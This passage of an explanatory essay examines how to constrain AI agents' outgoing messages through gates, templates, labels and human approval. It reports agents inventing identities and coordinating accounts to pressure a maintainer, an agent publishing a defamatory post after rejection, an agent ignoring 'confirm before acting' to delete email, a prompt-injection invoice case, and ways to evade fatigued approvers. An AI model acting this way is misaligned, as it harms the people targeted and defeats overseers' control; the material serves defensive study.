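The project's permissions stopped the agent from approving its own code, so the outcome depended on the maintainer's judgement. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. A gate could have helped with one part of the attack, the use of several accounts. The sending account is part of a message's envelope, so a gate can tie each agent to a single registered account, provided the agent has no other route to the internet. The maintainer would then have faced one insistent stranger instead of several people who seemed to agree.

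### Acceptable messages that add up to a campaign

Nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and it consists of requests that may each be harmless. Suppose the shop's agent sends the customer a friendly reminder about the exchange on day 46, another on day 47, and so on until day 60. A gate that judges each call separately allows the whole series if

`allow(m₁) and allow(m₂) and … and allow(m₁₅)`

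is true. One polite reminder is fine, so the gate has to allow it, and it then allows fifteen.

The gate can keep a history. A rule such as

`sent(reader, last 7 days) < 3`

stops the reminders, though it also stops an agent that needs four emails to arrange a delivery. A counter is harder to apply when the messages go to different readers or come from different accounts. An agent that wants a manager's approval could write once to each of five colleagues and ask them all to put in a word. In the AISI case, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A counter that started again with each run would have missed the connection.

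A counter also doesn't check the content of the messages. Five emails may each leave out a different drawback, so each looks balanced enough and the customer never learns the most important one. A checker would have to read the whole correspondence and know which facts mattered to catch this. It is also unclear how much repetition adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured.

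A campaign can also reach its target through other people. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little oversight. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands any new code. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then looked into his past contributions, searched the web for personal information, and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) adds that the agent replied to the closed proposal with a link to the post, which he took as a sign of how autonomously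 it was running.

The agent searched the web, published a post on its own blog and left a comment linking to it. Agents do each of these things every day for good reasons. The pressure came from the combination, because the link showed Shambaugh that the attack on his reputation was a response to his decision. A checker that read the post could have compared its statements about his contributions with the project's public history, but it would have had no record for checking the claim that he felt threatened.

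Shambaugh didn't give in, but the post influenced others. In a follow-up, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its post without reading his account. This is an informal estimate by the person the post attacked. He also acknowledged that a human might have told the agent to write the post. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he claims that he didn't commission the post or read it before the agent published it, which outsiders can't easily verify.

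In both incidents the maintainer resisted, and both became public because someone noticed. We can infer little from these two cases about how often such pressure works, because a maintainer who gave way to invented colleagues might never find out that they were invented.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the message

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that answers customers by email is clearly such a system. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the duty applies.

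A separate duty in the article covers published content. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* summarises it as a requirement to label AI-generated content, but for text the duty covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

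Telling readers that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade, though they have a right to know. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 92% of those who saw one believed it.

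The result may not carry over fully to the shop. The label described the model as an expert, which may have given the message some authority, and the participants had no money at stake. A customer who learns that a shop's bot is urging them to hurry might well be more suspicious. Still, the matplotlib case is consistent with the experiment. In its post, the agent complained openly about discrimination against AI agents, so readers knew an AI had written it, and many took its side.

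Labels are more useful against deception about identity. The false identities in the AISI case would have been useless if each message had carried a notice that the same AI agent had sent it. An agent that invents people won't add such a notice, so the mail system or the platform has to add it, as with the shop's notice about refunds. A customer who knows that an agent is writing can also ask to deal with a person instead.

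The shop could also disclose the goal it gave the agent: "This assistant suggests exchanges before refunds." The customer on day 20, who is entitled to a refund, would then know to ask for one. Gallegos and colleagues varied only what participants learned about the author, so their experiment did not test whether readers would resist a message better if they knew its purpose.

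## Templates and other limits on wording

Labels and disclosed goals give the reader more information about a message, but the agent can still write anything. A developer can prevent this by having the agent choose among templates that people at the shop have written in advance. Each template has slots for the details of the case, and each slot accepts only values of a stated type or from a stated record.

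### A refund template

The shop could give its agent a template called `refund_sent`:

"We sent a refund of {amount} to your {method} on {date}. The reference is {reference}."

| Slot | Type | What the gate compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| `amount` | dollars and cents | the amount in the payment system |
| `method` | "card" or "gift card" | the payment method in the payment system |
| `date` | a calendar date | the date of the payment |
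| `reference` | "R-" and four digits | the reference number of the payment |

The template also has a precondition, which the shop's records must meet before the text can go out:

`order.customer = ticket.customer`

`refund.order = order`

`refund.status = "sent"`

To use the template, the agent names it and supplies a value for each slot. The gate looks up the order, tests the precondition and compares the four values with the payment record. If the precondition holds and the values match, the software assembles the text and emails it to the address on the ticket. The developer can instead have the software copy the values from the record, so that the agent chooses only the template and the order.

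On day 45 the shop has sent no refund, so the precondition fails and the false report can't go out. The agent also can't send the promise or the slanted email, because neither has a template. The correct refusal has its own template, with the precondition `30 < days ≤ 60` and a sentence that gives the last day for an exchange.

Unlike claim checking, templates don't require a model to interpret each message. People settle the meaning when they write the template, so the gate only compares values. Templates also keep outsiders' words out of the message. An injected command can't add a sentence, though it may still influence which template the agent picks.

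### How many messages the agent can send

Suppose the shop has 40 templates, each with one slot that has five options, such as reasons for a delay. The agent can then choose among 40 × 5 = 200 messages. Each choice conveys log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An employee who spends a minute on each message can read all 200 in less than three and a half hours.

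Slots that the gate checks against a record don't increase this number. Reference numbers, for example, differ from customer to customer, but the agent can't choose them, so the employee can read the template once with sample values.

By contrast, a free slot that accepts any 100 characters from the 26 letters and the space adds 100 × log₂ 27, or about 475 bits. That is about 10¹⁴³ possible strings. Most are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁴³ to read. The slot could easily hold the promise "We will refund you in full", which takes up 26 characters.

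### Slots in India's SMS templates

Fraudsters in India have exploited such slots on a large scale. Businesses there must register templates for their commercial text messages with the telephone companies. The wording is fixed, but variable parts such as links and callback numbers can differ between recipients. The country's telecom regulator, TRAI (2025), reports that spam investigations found malicious links, app downloads and phone numbers inserted into approved templates without detection. The telephone companies had no record of what each slot was for, so their software couldn't identify which values to check.

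TRAI had tried to limit the slots before. In February 2023 it told the companies to allow only two per template, or three if they recorded a reason. It also banned slots that were adjacent or separated only by a space or a comma, presumably because they work like one longer slot. In May 2023 it allowed more slots in special cases if the sender declared the purpose of each, and it limited links and callback numbers to approved ones. Two and a half years later, the companies had implemented neither order, according to TRAI's *Measures to curb misuse of Headers and Content Templates* (2025).

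The new direction requires a tag on every slot, and each tag has its own check:

| Tag | Check |
|---|---|
| `#url#` | the link must match one the sender has registered |
| `#cbn#` | the callback number must match a registered one |
| `#email#` | the value must have the form of an email address |
| `#numeric#` | the value must consist of digits |
| `#alphanumeric#` | letters and numbers, at most 40 characters |

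Only the checks on links and callback numbers compare the value with a record. A fraudster's own email address passes because its form is valid. A 40-character value drawn from 26 letters and ten digits can carry about 207 bits, enough for a phone number and the words "call to keep your account". The tags block the methods that fraudsters had used most visibly, but checking only a value's type restricts little when the type is broad.

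TRAI gave the companies 30 days to start checking. For the next 60 days, they could log messages that failed the check and still deliver them. After that, they had to reject them. On this timetable, rejection was due to begin by mid-February 2026, though the companies' record with the earlier orders is a reason not to assume they met that date. A shop could also log failures for a while before it starts blocking messages, to learn how many legitimate ones a new check would stop.

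### Answers from a preset list

AI safety researchers were interested in preset answers well before companies used agents to write email. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape human control. At least one possible answer, `e`, would lead people to release the Oracle, perhaps through trickery or blackmail.

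Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth Oracle" may choose only from a list `L` of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. It can't give the answer it would prefer, `e`, because `e` isn't on the list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that.

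A length limit would not help the shop, because even a one-word "Yes" to "Will you refund me?" is a promise. In the Oracle model, an answer on the list is safe whenever the system gives it, but "We sent a refund" is false if the shop hasn't sent one. The shop therefore needs a list of templates and a precondition for each one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. In their example, people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They ask two Oracles for 5 bits each. If nobody can check one half of the answer before the other arrives, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

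A single system can do the same over several answers if its reward depends on the whole series, so the paper requires a separate reward for each answer. A shop that trains its agent on whether the conversation ends in a kept sale breaks that requirement. Its 200 messages form 40,000 ordered pairs, and reading one pair a minute would take about 667 hours.

A preset answer can also make itself true. If an Oracle predicts that a stock will rise and investors read the prediction, they may bid up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the system gives one. With `R` for the reward, `o` for the answer given and `∅` for no answer, the condition is

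`argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))`

where both sides range over the answers `o′` in `L`. The shop would break this condition with a template such as "We expect this lamp to sell out by {date}", because sending it to 400 customers could cause the rush it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that a system with a lot of freedom in phrasing may choose a wording that fulfils its own prediction. A fixed list removes the choice of wording but not the choice of which prediction to make.

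The paper's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, doesn't restrict the wording but changes the system's incentive. The system earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic process scores it against what happened, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. This works for predictions that someone can score later, but not for messages such as refund emails, which aren't predictions.

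### True templates that still mislead

Even if every slot matches its record, a template can reach the customer at the wrong time. Suppose the agent sends "You can still exchange your order" at 11 p.m. on day 60, the last day for exchanges, and the customer reads it the next morning. The precondition held when the gate tested it, but the exchange period is now over. The template should give the last date instead of using the word "still". A refund confirmation that arrives twice is true both times, but the customer may expect a second payment, so the precondition should also require that no confirmation with the same reference has already been sent.

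The agent can also pick a template that is true but doesn't fit the customer's request. On day 20, for example, it could answer a refund request with the template about exchanges. The shop can prevent this by requiring `days > 30` before the agent may offer only an exchange. It can't as easily stop the agent from sending the ordinary refusal to a customer who writes on day 45 that the lamp arrived broken. That refusal states the returns policy correctly, but the law in many countries gives buyers of faulty goods separate rights. A model has to read the customer's email to determine whether it reports a fault.

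None of these checks catches an incorrect record. If the courier marked the parcel as delivered 17 days before it arrived, the slot and the precondition both use the wrong date. The refusal then looks exact, so the customer may be less likely to question it. A sentence inviting corrections to the delivery date would give the customer a way to object.

Readers may also take fixed wording to mean more than it does. For example, a customer told "We sent a refund on October 3" could expect the money that day. This problem is easier to fix in a template than in free text, because thousands of customers read the same sentence. The shop can ask a sample of them what they understood and then improve the wording.

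### Messages between controllers and pilots

Aviation has used fixed wording for decades. Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) let air traffic controllers and pilots exchange text messages as well as speak by radio. The standard messages have slots for specific types of value, as in "CLIMB TO (level)" or "CROSS (position) AT OR BEFORE (time)". The pilot answers an instruction with one of a few standard replies, mainly WILCO (will comply), UNABLE or STANDBY.

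The *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* (2016) from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explains why controllers should compose instructions from standard messages. Such messages reduce typing errors and misunderstandings, and they help people whose first language isn't English. Software can also process them, so an aircraft's computer can load a new route directly from the message, and the ground system can check whether the aircraft follows it.

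Pilots nevertheless misread some standard messages. ICAO warns that they sometimes take a message beginning with EXPECT, which is meant for planning, as permission to act. *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, a January 2026 notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes crews over the North Atlantic mishandling the message "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE", which gives them a new route. The FAA reminds crews that the message does not mean "cleared as filed", which would approve the route they had planned.

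The air traffic centre at Gander, Canada, reported 475 cases of aircraft off their assigned track in 2025, 71% more than the year before, according to NBAA (2026), a business aviation association. Misreading does not explain all of these cases, since crews also loaded routes late or incorrectly and the clearance procedures had just changed. Partly because of these problems, Gander resumed giving such clearances by voice in May 2025, though it planned to return to data link.

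Two messages that are each correct can also have the wrong meaning together. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 39,000 feet and then adds, in a separate message, that it must reach 37,000 feet by a certain time. The controller means 37,000 feet as a step in the climb, but the second message changes the final altitude to 37,000 feet. ICAO tells controllers to resend the whole clearance as one message. The shop could likewise put the refund refusal and the exchange deadline in one template, so that the agent can't send one without the other.

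CPDLC also has a free text option. ICAO tells controllers to avoid it, to keep it for non-routine and emergency situations, and to use it only when it does not change the airspace they are protecting for the aircraft. Even then, they should use standard phrases. The American FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* forbids controllers in domestic en route airspace from giving control instructions in free text. The only correct reply to a free text message is ROGER, which means that the pilot has received it. On some systems, a pilot can answer a yes-or-no question sent as free text only by sending a separate message.

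CPDLC's designers kept free text because no list of standard messages covers every situation. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, gives the loss of radio contact as an example in *CPDLC Design and Implementation Safety Considerations*. It also warns that free text leads to more misunderstanding, through ambiguity or errors in grammar and spelling. ATNS, South Africa's air traffic service, reports in *CPDLC Free Text Messages* (2019) that its new system has more standard messages, so controllers can use less free text.

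A larger set of standard messages can cause other problems. *Improper Use of Certain Pre-Formatted CPDLC Message Elements* (2018), by ASECNA, an agency that manages airspace for a group of mostly African countries, describes a controller who wanted an aircraft to climb quickly. The controller sent "cruise climb to FL370", which permits a slow climb in small steps as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. ASECNA suggests that there may be too many standard messages for people to find the right one easily, or that there may be none for the situation. A language model can read a long list quickly, but if the list has no suitable message, the nearest match may be misleading.

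### The reply nobody foresaw

Many companies use a language model because customers ask things that nobody planned for. A customer might ask whether her mother, who has arthritis, can change the lamp's bulb without tools. The shop has no template for that question. A good answer may prevent a return, while a standard paragraph about returns would annoy the customer without answering her question.

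The shop can add a template for these cases: "I have passed your question to a colleague, who will reply by {date}." This is safer than making the agent choose the nearest match, but it gives up much of the benefit. If the 40 templates fit 80% of the 400 emails a day, employees still have to answer 80. Adding templates would help, but rare questions vary so much that each new template fits fewer emails than the last.

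A mixed message is a compromise. The agent uses templates for commitments and for facts about the order, such as refunds, prices and deadlines, and writes everything else freely. Its tool takes a template, the slot values and a note:

`send_reply(template, slots, note)`

The mail system puts the template text in a box headed "From our records" and puts the note below it, under the heading "Written by our AI assistant". The gate checks the box as before. The gate can also ban digits, currency signs and links from the note. This keeps out most amounts and web addresses, but amounts written in words, such as "in full" or "a hundred and twenty dollars", still get through.

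The example of the customer with the arthritic mother shows that the two parts overlap. "The bulb unscrews by hand" is a factual claim, and the customer may buy the lamp because of it. The shop could check it against the product manual, if the manual covers the bulb. If every factual claim needed a template, the agent couldn't answer the question, so the shop has to decide which facts are important enough to require one.

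### Whether the note can undo the template

Suppose the box on day 45 correctly refuses the refund and gives the last date for an exchange. The agent could add any of these notes, none of which contains a digit, a currency sign or a link:

| Note | Effect |
|---|---|
| "The message above is automatic. Send the lamp back and we will refund you in full." | promises the refund that the box refuses |
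| "Don't worry about the date, we are flexible." | may waive the deadline |
| "Honestly, most people find exchanges a nuisance." | discourages the only option the customer has left |
| "I am sorry the lamp didn't suit your mother." | does no harm |

The note can therefore undo the box, because adding text preserves some properties of a message and destroys others. If the box contains the exchange deadline, the whole message contains it, whatever the note adds. But a box that promises nothing can be part of a message that makes a promise, and a clear box can be part of a confusing message. With `b` for the box and `n` for the note, the gate can rely on

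`contains(b, deadline) → contains(b + n, deadline)`

but no such rule holds for `makes_no_promise` or `does_not_mislead`.

The box still helps, because the customer gets an accurate statement even if the note is wrong, and a careful reader can notice the conflict. If a dispute follows, both sides have a record of what the shop's systems showed that day. But the box may also make the note more credible, since a customer who sees correct order details above a note has more reason to trust it. The fraud with Indian text messages similarly used approved wording to carry a harmful link.

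Controllers and pilots can use free text more safely because they have training and a shared rule about what it may be used for. An American pilot who receives an instruction in free text has reason to question it. Few customers know of a similar rule for a shop's emails. The shop's notice about reference numbers is meant to give them one, but a note can contradict it.

Sending the box as a separate email doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can contradict it in the next email. The shop could instead turn off the note for an entire conversation. If its contact form asks customers to choose between "refund or exchange" and "question about a product", the gate can allow only templates in refund conversations. The gate can enforce this exactly, because the customer makes the choice, not the model.

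A customer who selects "refund or exchange" and also asks about the bulb would then have to wait for an employee. Another customer may select "question about a product" but ask for a refund in the last line, and the agent could still answer with a promise in free text.

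## Human approval before sending

An employee who reads the agent's free-text notes before they go out could stop a promise that no template allows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call a pause for human approval the most common safeguard for AI agents. Approval suits messages because a person can imagine how the customer will read the email, which an automated gate can't do. But the approver has to notice the problem, and researchers have begun to measure how often people do.

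### Five forms of approval

| Form | What the person does | What happens if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | opens the agent's draft, edits it and sends it | the draft stays in its folder |
| Confirm each message | allows or denies each call to the sending tool | the call waits |
| Supervised sending | watches messages go out and can stop the agent | the message goes out |
| Delayed sending with recall | can cancel a message during a waiting period | the message goes out when the period ends |
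| Approval by sample | reads a random share of the messages before they go out | the others go out unread |

In the draft-only form, the agent has no sending tool, so a person sends each draft. If the shop wants a person to confirm each message instead, the agent calls `send_email` as usual and the gate holds the call until someone answers. Confirming may take one click, so someone could approve a message without opening it, whereas a person who sends a draft has at least opened it.

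The pause has to be built into the gate, not just written in the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Supervised sending has the same weakness, because the customer may already have the email by the time the supervisor reacts.

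With delayed sending, the shop might hold every email for 30 minutes. The software can delete the email during that time, but the shop usually can't recall it once it reaches the customer's mail provider. A delay helps when new information arrives late, for example if the refund call fails a minute after the agent has written the confirmation. However, emails go out unless someone stops them, so on a busy day, when nobody has time to check, they all get sent.

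Reading a random sample of an agent's messages is better for finding a repeated mistake than for stopping any one message. Suppose the agent makes two unauthorised promises a day in its 400 emails, and an employee reads a random 5%. The chance that she sees at least one of that day's promises is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Over 30 days the agent makes 60 promises, most of which reach customers unchecked, and the chance that she sees at least one is about 95%. If she recognises only a third of the bad promises she reads, the chance that she recognises at least one in that time is about 64%.

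For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people who work with coding agents set limits in advance, watch the agent work or review the result afterwards, depending on risk, trust and time pressure. Reviewing afterwards makes more sense for code than for messages to customers, because a developer can often undo a bad change, while the shop can only send the customer another message.

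### What an approver needs

An approver has to see the message itself, with its recipient and attachments. The agent's own summary is no substitute, because "Reply about exchange options, please approve" would be a fair description of the slanted email. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the approval screen take these details from the software's record of the call, and that the software check again if anything changes after the review. A gate can do this by storing a fingerprint, a short code computed from the approved contents:

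`approved = hash(to, subject, body, attachments)`

Just before sending, the gate computes the code again and blocks the email if the two codes differ, so the customer gets exactly what the employee approved.

The approver also needs the facts, and these differ between the four replies to the refund request.

| Email | What the approver must see besides the text |
|---|---|
| The correct refusal | the delivery date and the refund policy |
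| The false report | the payment record |
| The promise | the delivery date and the refund policy |
| The slanted email | the customer's question and the options still open |

A person asked to approve a message may need to know what the agent did several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. A command hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so a person who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

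Approvers also need time, but the shop has an incentive to cut it because it uses an agent to save work. Approvers must also be free to refuse an email, and they will learn not to if their manager counts how many they clear per hour.

A refusal should also cover reworded versions of the same message. If the agent may rephrase a promise and ask again, and the employee catches it 60% of the time on each independent reading, the chance that at least one of three versions gets through is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out a whole approach. For the shop, "no refund on this order" should apply for the rest of the conversation. A mistaken approval is also costly, because the shop can hardly disown a promise that its own employee has read.

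### Doctors checking drafts with errors

The closest test of human approval for agents' messages comes from medicine. Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals use language models to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) used a simulation to test how well doctors check such drafts.

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts. Four contained serious errors:

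- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 65% of the doctors missed each of the four errors, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

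At least 65% of the doctors missed the error in a draft and at most 45% sent that draft unchanged, so at least 20% edited it and still left the error in. A shop that logs how often its employees change the agent's wording therefore can't use the log as evidence that they check the facts.

The study was small, with 20 doctors and four errors, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. Doctors may read more carefully when they know the patient and could do real harm. On the other hand, the test was probably too easy because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and one would hope for far fewer in practice. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, rarer errors would be even harder to catch.

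Doctors seem much more selective about AI drafts in real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies, seven of them in live hospital systems. In the three pilots that reported how often clinicians used the drafts, the average was never above 20%. In one, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The software typically let them start from the draft or from a blank reply, so refusing a draft took no more effort than accepting it.

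These figures are compatible with the simulation. A doctor may discard a draft because it is too long, too sweet in tone or beside the point, and the usage rates don't measure how many errors remained in the drafts doctors used. Encouragingly, physicians in one live trial kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. This suggests draft-only approval works best when the approver treats the draft as raw material and could have written the reply alone.

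Careful review uses up much of the time an agent is supposed to save. Two of the live studies in Hu and colleagues' review found no significant change in how long clinicians took to reply, and in one of them reading time rose. Every study that compared lengths found the AI drafts longer than human replies. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that a New York University study found the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, but reviewing and editing them might offset that saving.

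### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests in a row often read them less carefully, a tendency researchers call approval fatigue. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs commands on their computers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

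These were shell commands (typed instructions to a computer, such as to delete a file or run a program), not messages. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier. The testers risked none of their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Low stakes could explain the poor overall result but not the fall within a session, since the stakes stayed the same. Part of the fall may have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly were perhaps more likely to reach 50 prompts.

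Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for a whole task. Most single prompts are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. People also reject plans because they prefer another approach, not only because they spot a danger. Still, the difference gives the shop a reason to ask its employees to approve fewer, larger decisions, such as how to handle a complaint, instead of each email about it.

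*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents that damaged files and links 105 to problems with user review. In 80 reports, the user had turned off approval prompts or let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

Fatigue can also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for open-source projects, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's decisions, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

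The agents may have improved, in which case it was reasonable to approve more of their work. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out, but they think habituation is more likely because reviewers also commented less. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so that argument is weaker than it looks. They suggest rotating the reviewers and having a second person check when someone has approved a long series without a refusal, which is sensible under either explanation.

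The shop could copy Anthropic's method to test how well its own approvers catch false reports. The software would occasionally put a prepared false report into the approval queue, record the approver's decision and block the email whatever the decision. After a few hundred such tests, the shop would have a miss rate for its own approvers, emails and workload.

### Screens that show the consequences

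Approvers may also miss harm because the screen doesn't show them what they need. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent working with email, documents or purchases. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
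|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen showed a quote of the user's restriction, followed just above the buttons by the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It also showed that the agent was about to send this file to the auditor. The screen did not label the request a violation, so the volunteers still had to judge whether sending the file would break the restriction.

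Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. It was 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost 4 points to a gain of nearly 20. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the arranged screen did no better than the log. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

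For the false report, a screen of this kind could show the employee this text: "This email says that we have sent a refund. The payment system lists no refund for this order." The second sentence comes from a record. The first is an interpretation of the email's body that a model would have to supply. If the model misreads the email, the screen will reassure the employee about a message she should stop. Hossain and colleagues also worry about confident but wrong summaries, and have not yet tested whether people notice them. Their own system avoids part of the problem by tracking which files the agent built from which data, but this helps an approver check attachments much more than sentences.

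### When fewer requests catch more harm

If attention runs out, asking about everything may protect customers less than asking about some things. Suppose the agent writes `N` emails, of which `H` are harmful. A filter passes `n` emails to the approver, including a share `s` of the harmful ones, and sends the rest directly. Let `c(n)` be the share of harmful emails that the approver catches among those she reads. An approver who reads everything catches `H × c(N)`, and one who reads only the filtered emails catches `H × s × c(n)`. The filter is better if

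`s × c(n) > c(N)`

An employee at the shop has an hour a day for approvals. If she reads all 400 emails, she has 9 seconds for each. If the shop sends 320 emails from templates and shows her only the 80 with free text, she has 45 seconds for each. Suppose that 8 of the 400 emails are harmful and 6 of those contain free text, and that she catches 20% of the harmful emails at the faster pace and 50% at the slower one. (These rates are assumptions.)

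| What she reads | Harmful emails among them | Share she catches | Harmful emails caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 emails | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| The 80 with free text | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| A random 80 | 1.6 on average | 50% | 0.8 |

Here the filter helps if it passes on more than 40% of the harmful emails (20% divided by 50%). The random sample contains only a fifth of them, so reading less helps only if the shop can choose what to read better than by chance. The shop also has to keep checking how it chooses, because an agent that learns which emails a person reads might put its promises in the others.

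Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached the same conclusion with a simulation of a coding agent's approval requests. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, called its capacity, and each further request lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

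The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying a harmful request among harmless ones. When the reviewer had to check 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless requests succeeded 40% of the time. When the reviewer had to check only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless requests. A shop that confirms every email before sending is open to a similar attack, since anyone can send its support address 50 trivial questions before a harmful request.

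Yan's experiment is a useful counterweight, because fewer requests did not make people more careful in it. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They worked under one of three arrangements:

- One group had to approve every action. These participants answered 18 prompts each and blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions.
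- In another group, a model let harmless-looking actions through and passed on 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group blocked about 54%.
- The remaining participants first set their own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They answered 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40%.

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved most of what they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. One of the actions was a message, a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Of the 34 participants who had to approve everything, 7 let it through, compared with 15 of the 31 whose own rule sent the post back to them.

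Yan can't fully explain the difference, and the assignment was not completely random because she recruited extra people for the rule-writing group later. One possibility is that having set rules made people feel protected. The whole session also took only about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In the formula, `c` did not rise when `n` fell from 18 to 10 or 11, so the filter brought no gain. The argument for fewer requests applies to an employee with 400 emails but may not apply to an owner who approves a dozen a day.

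### Letters and commands

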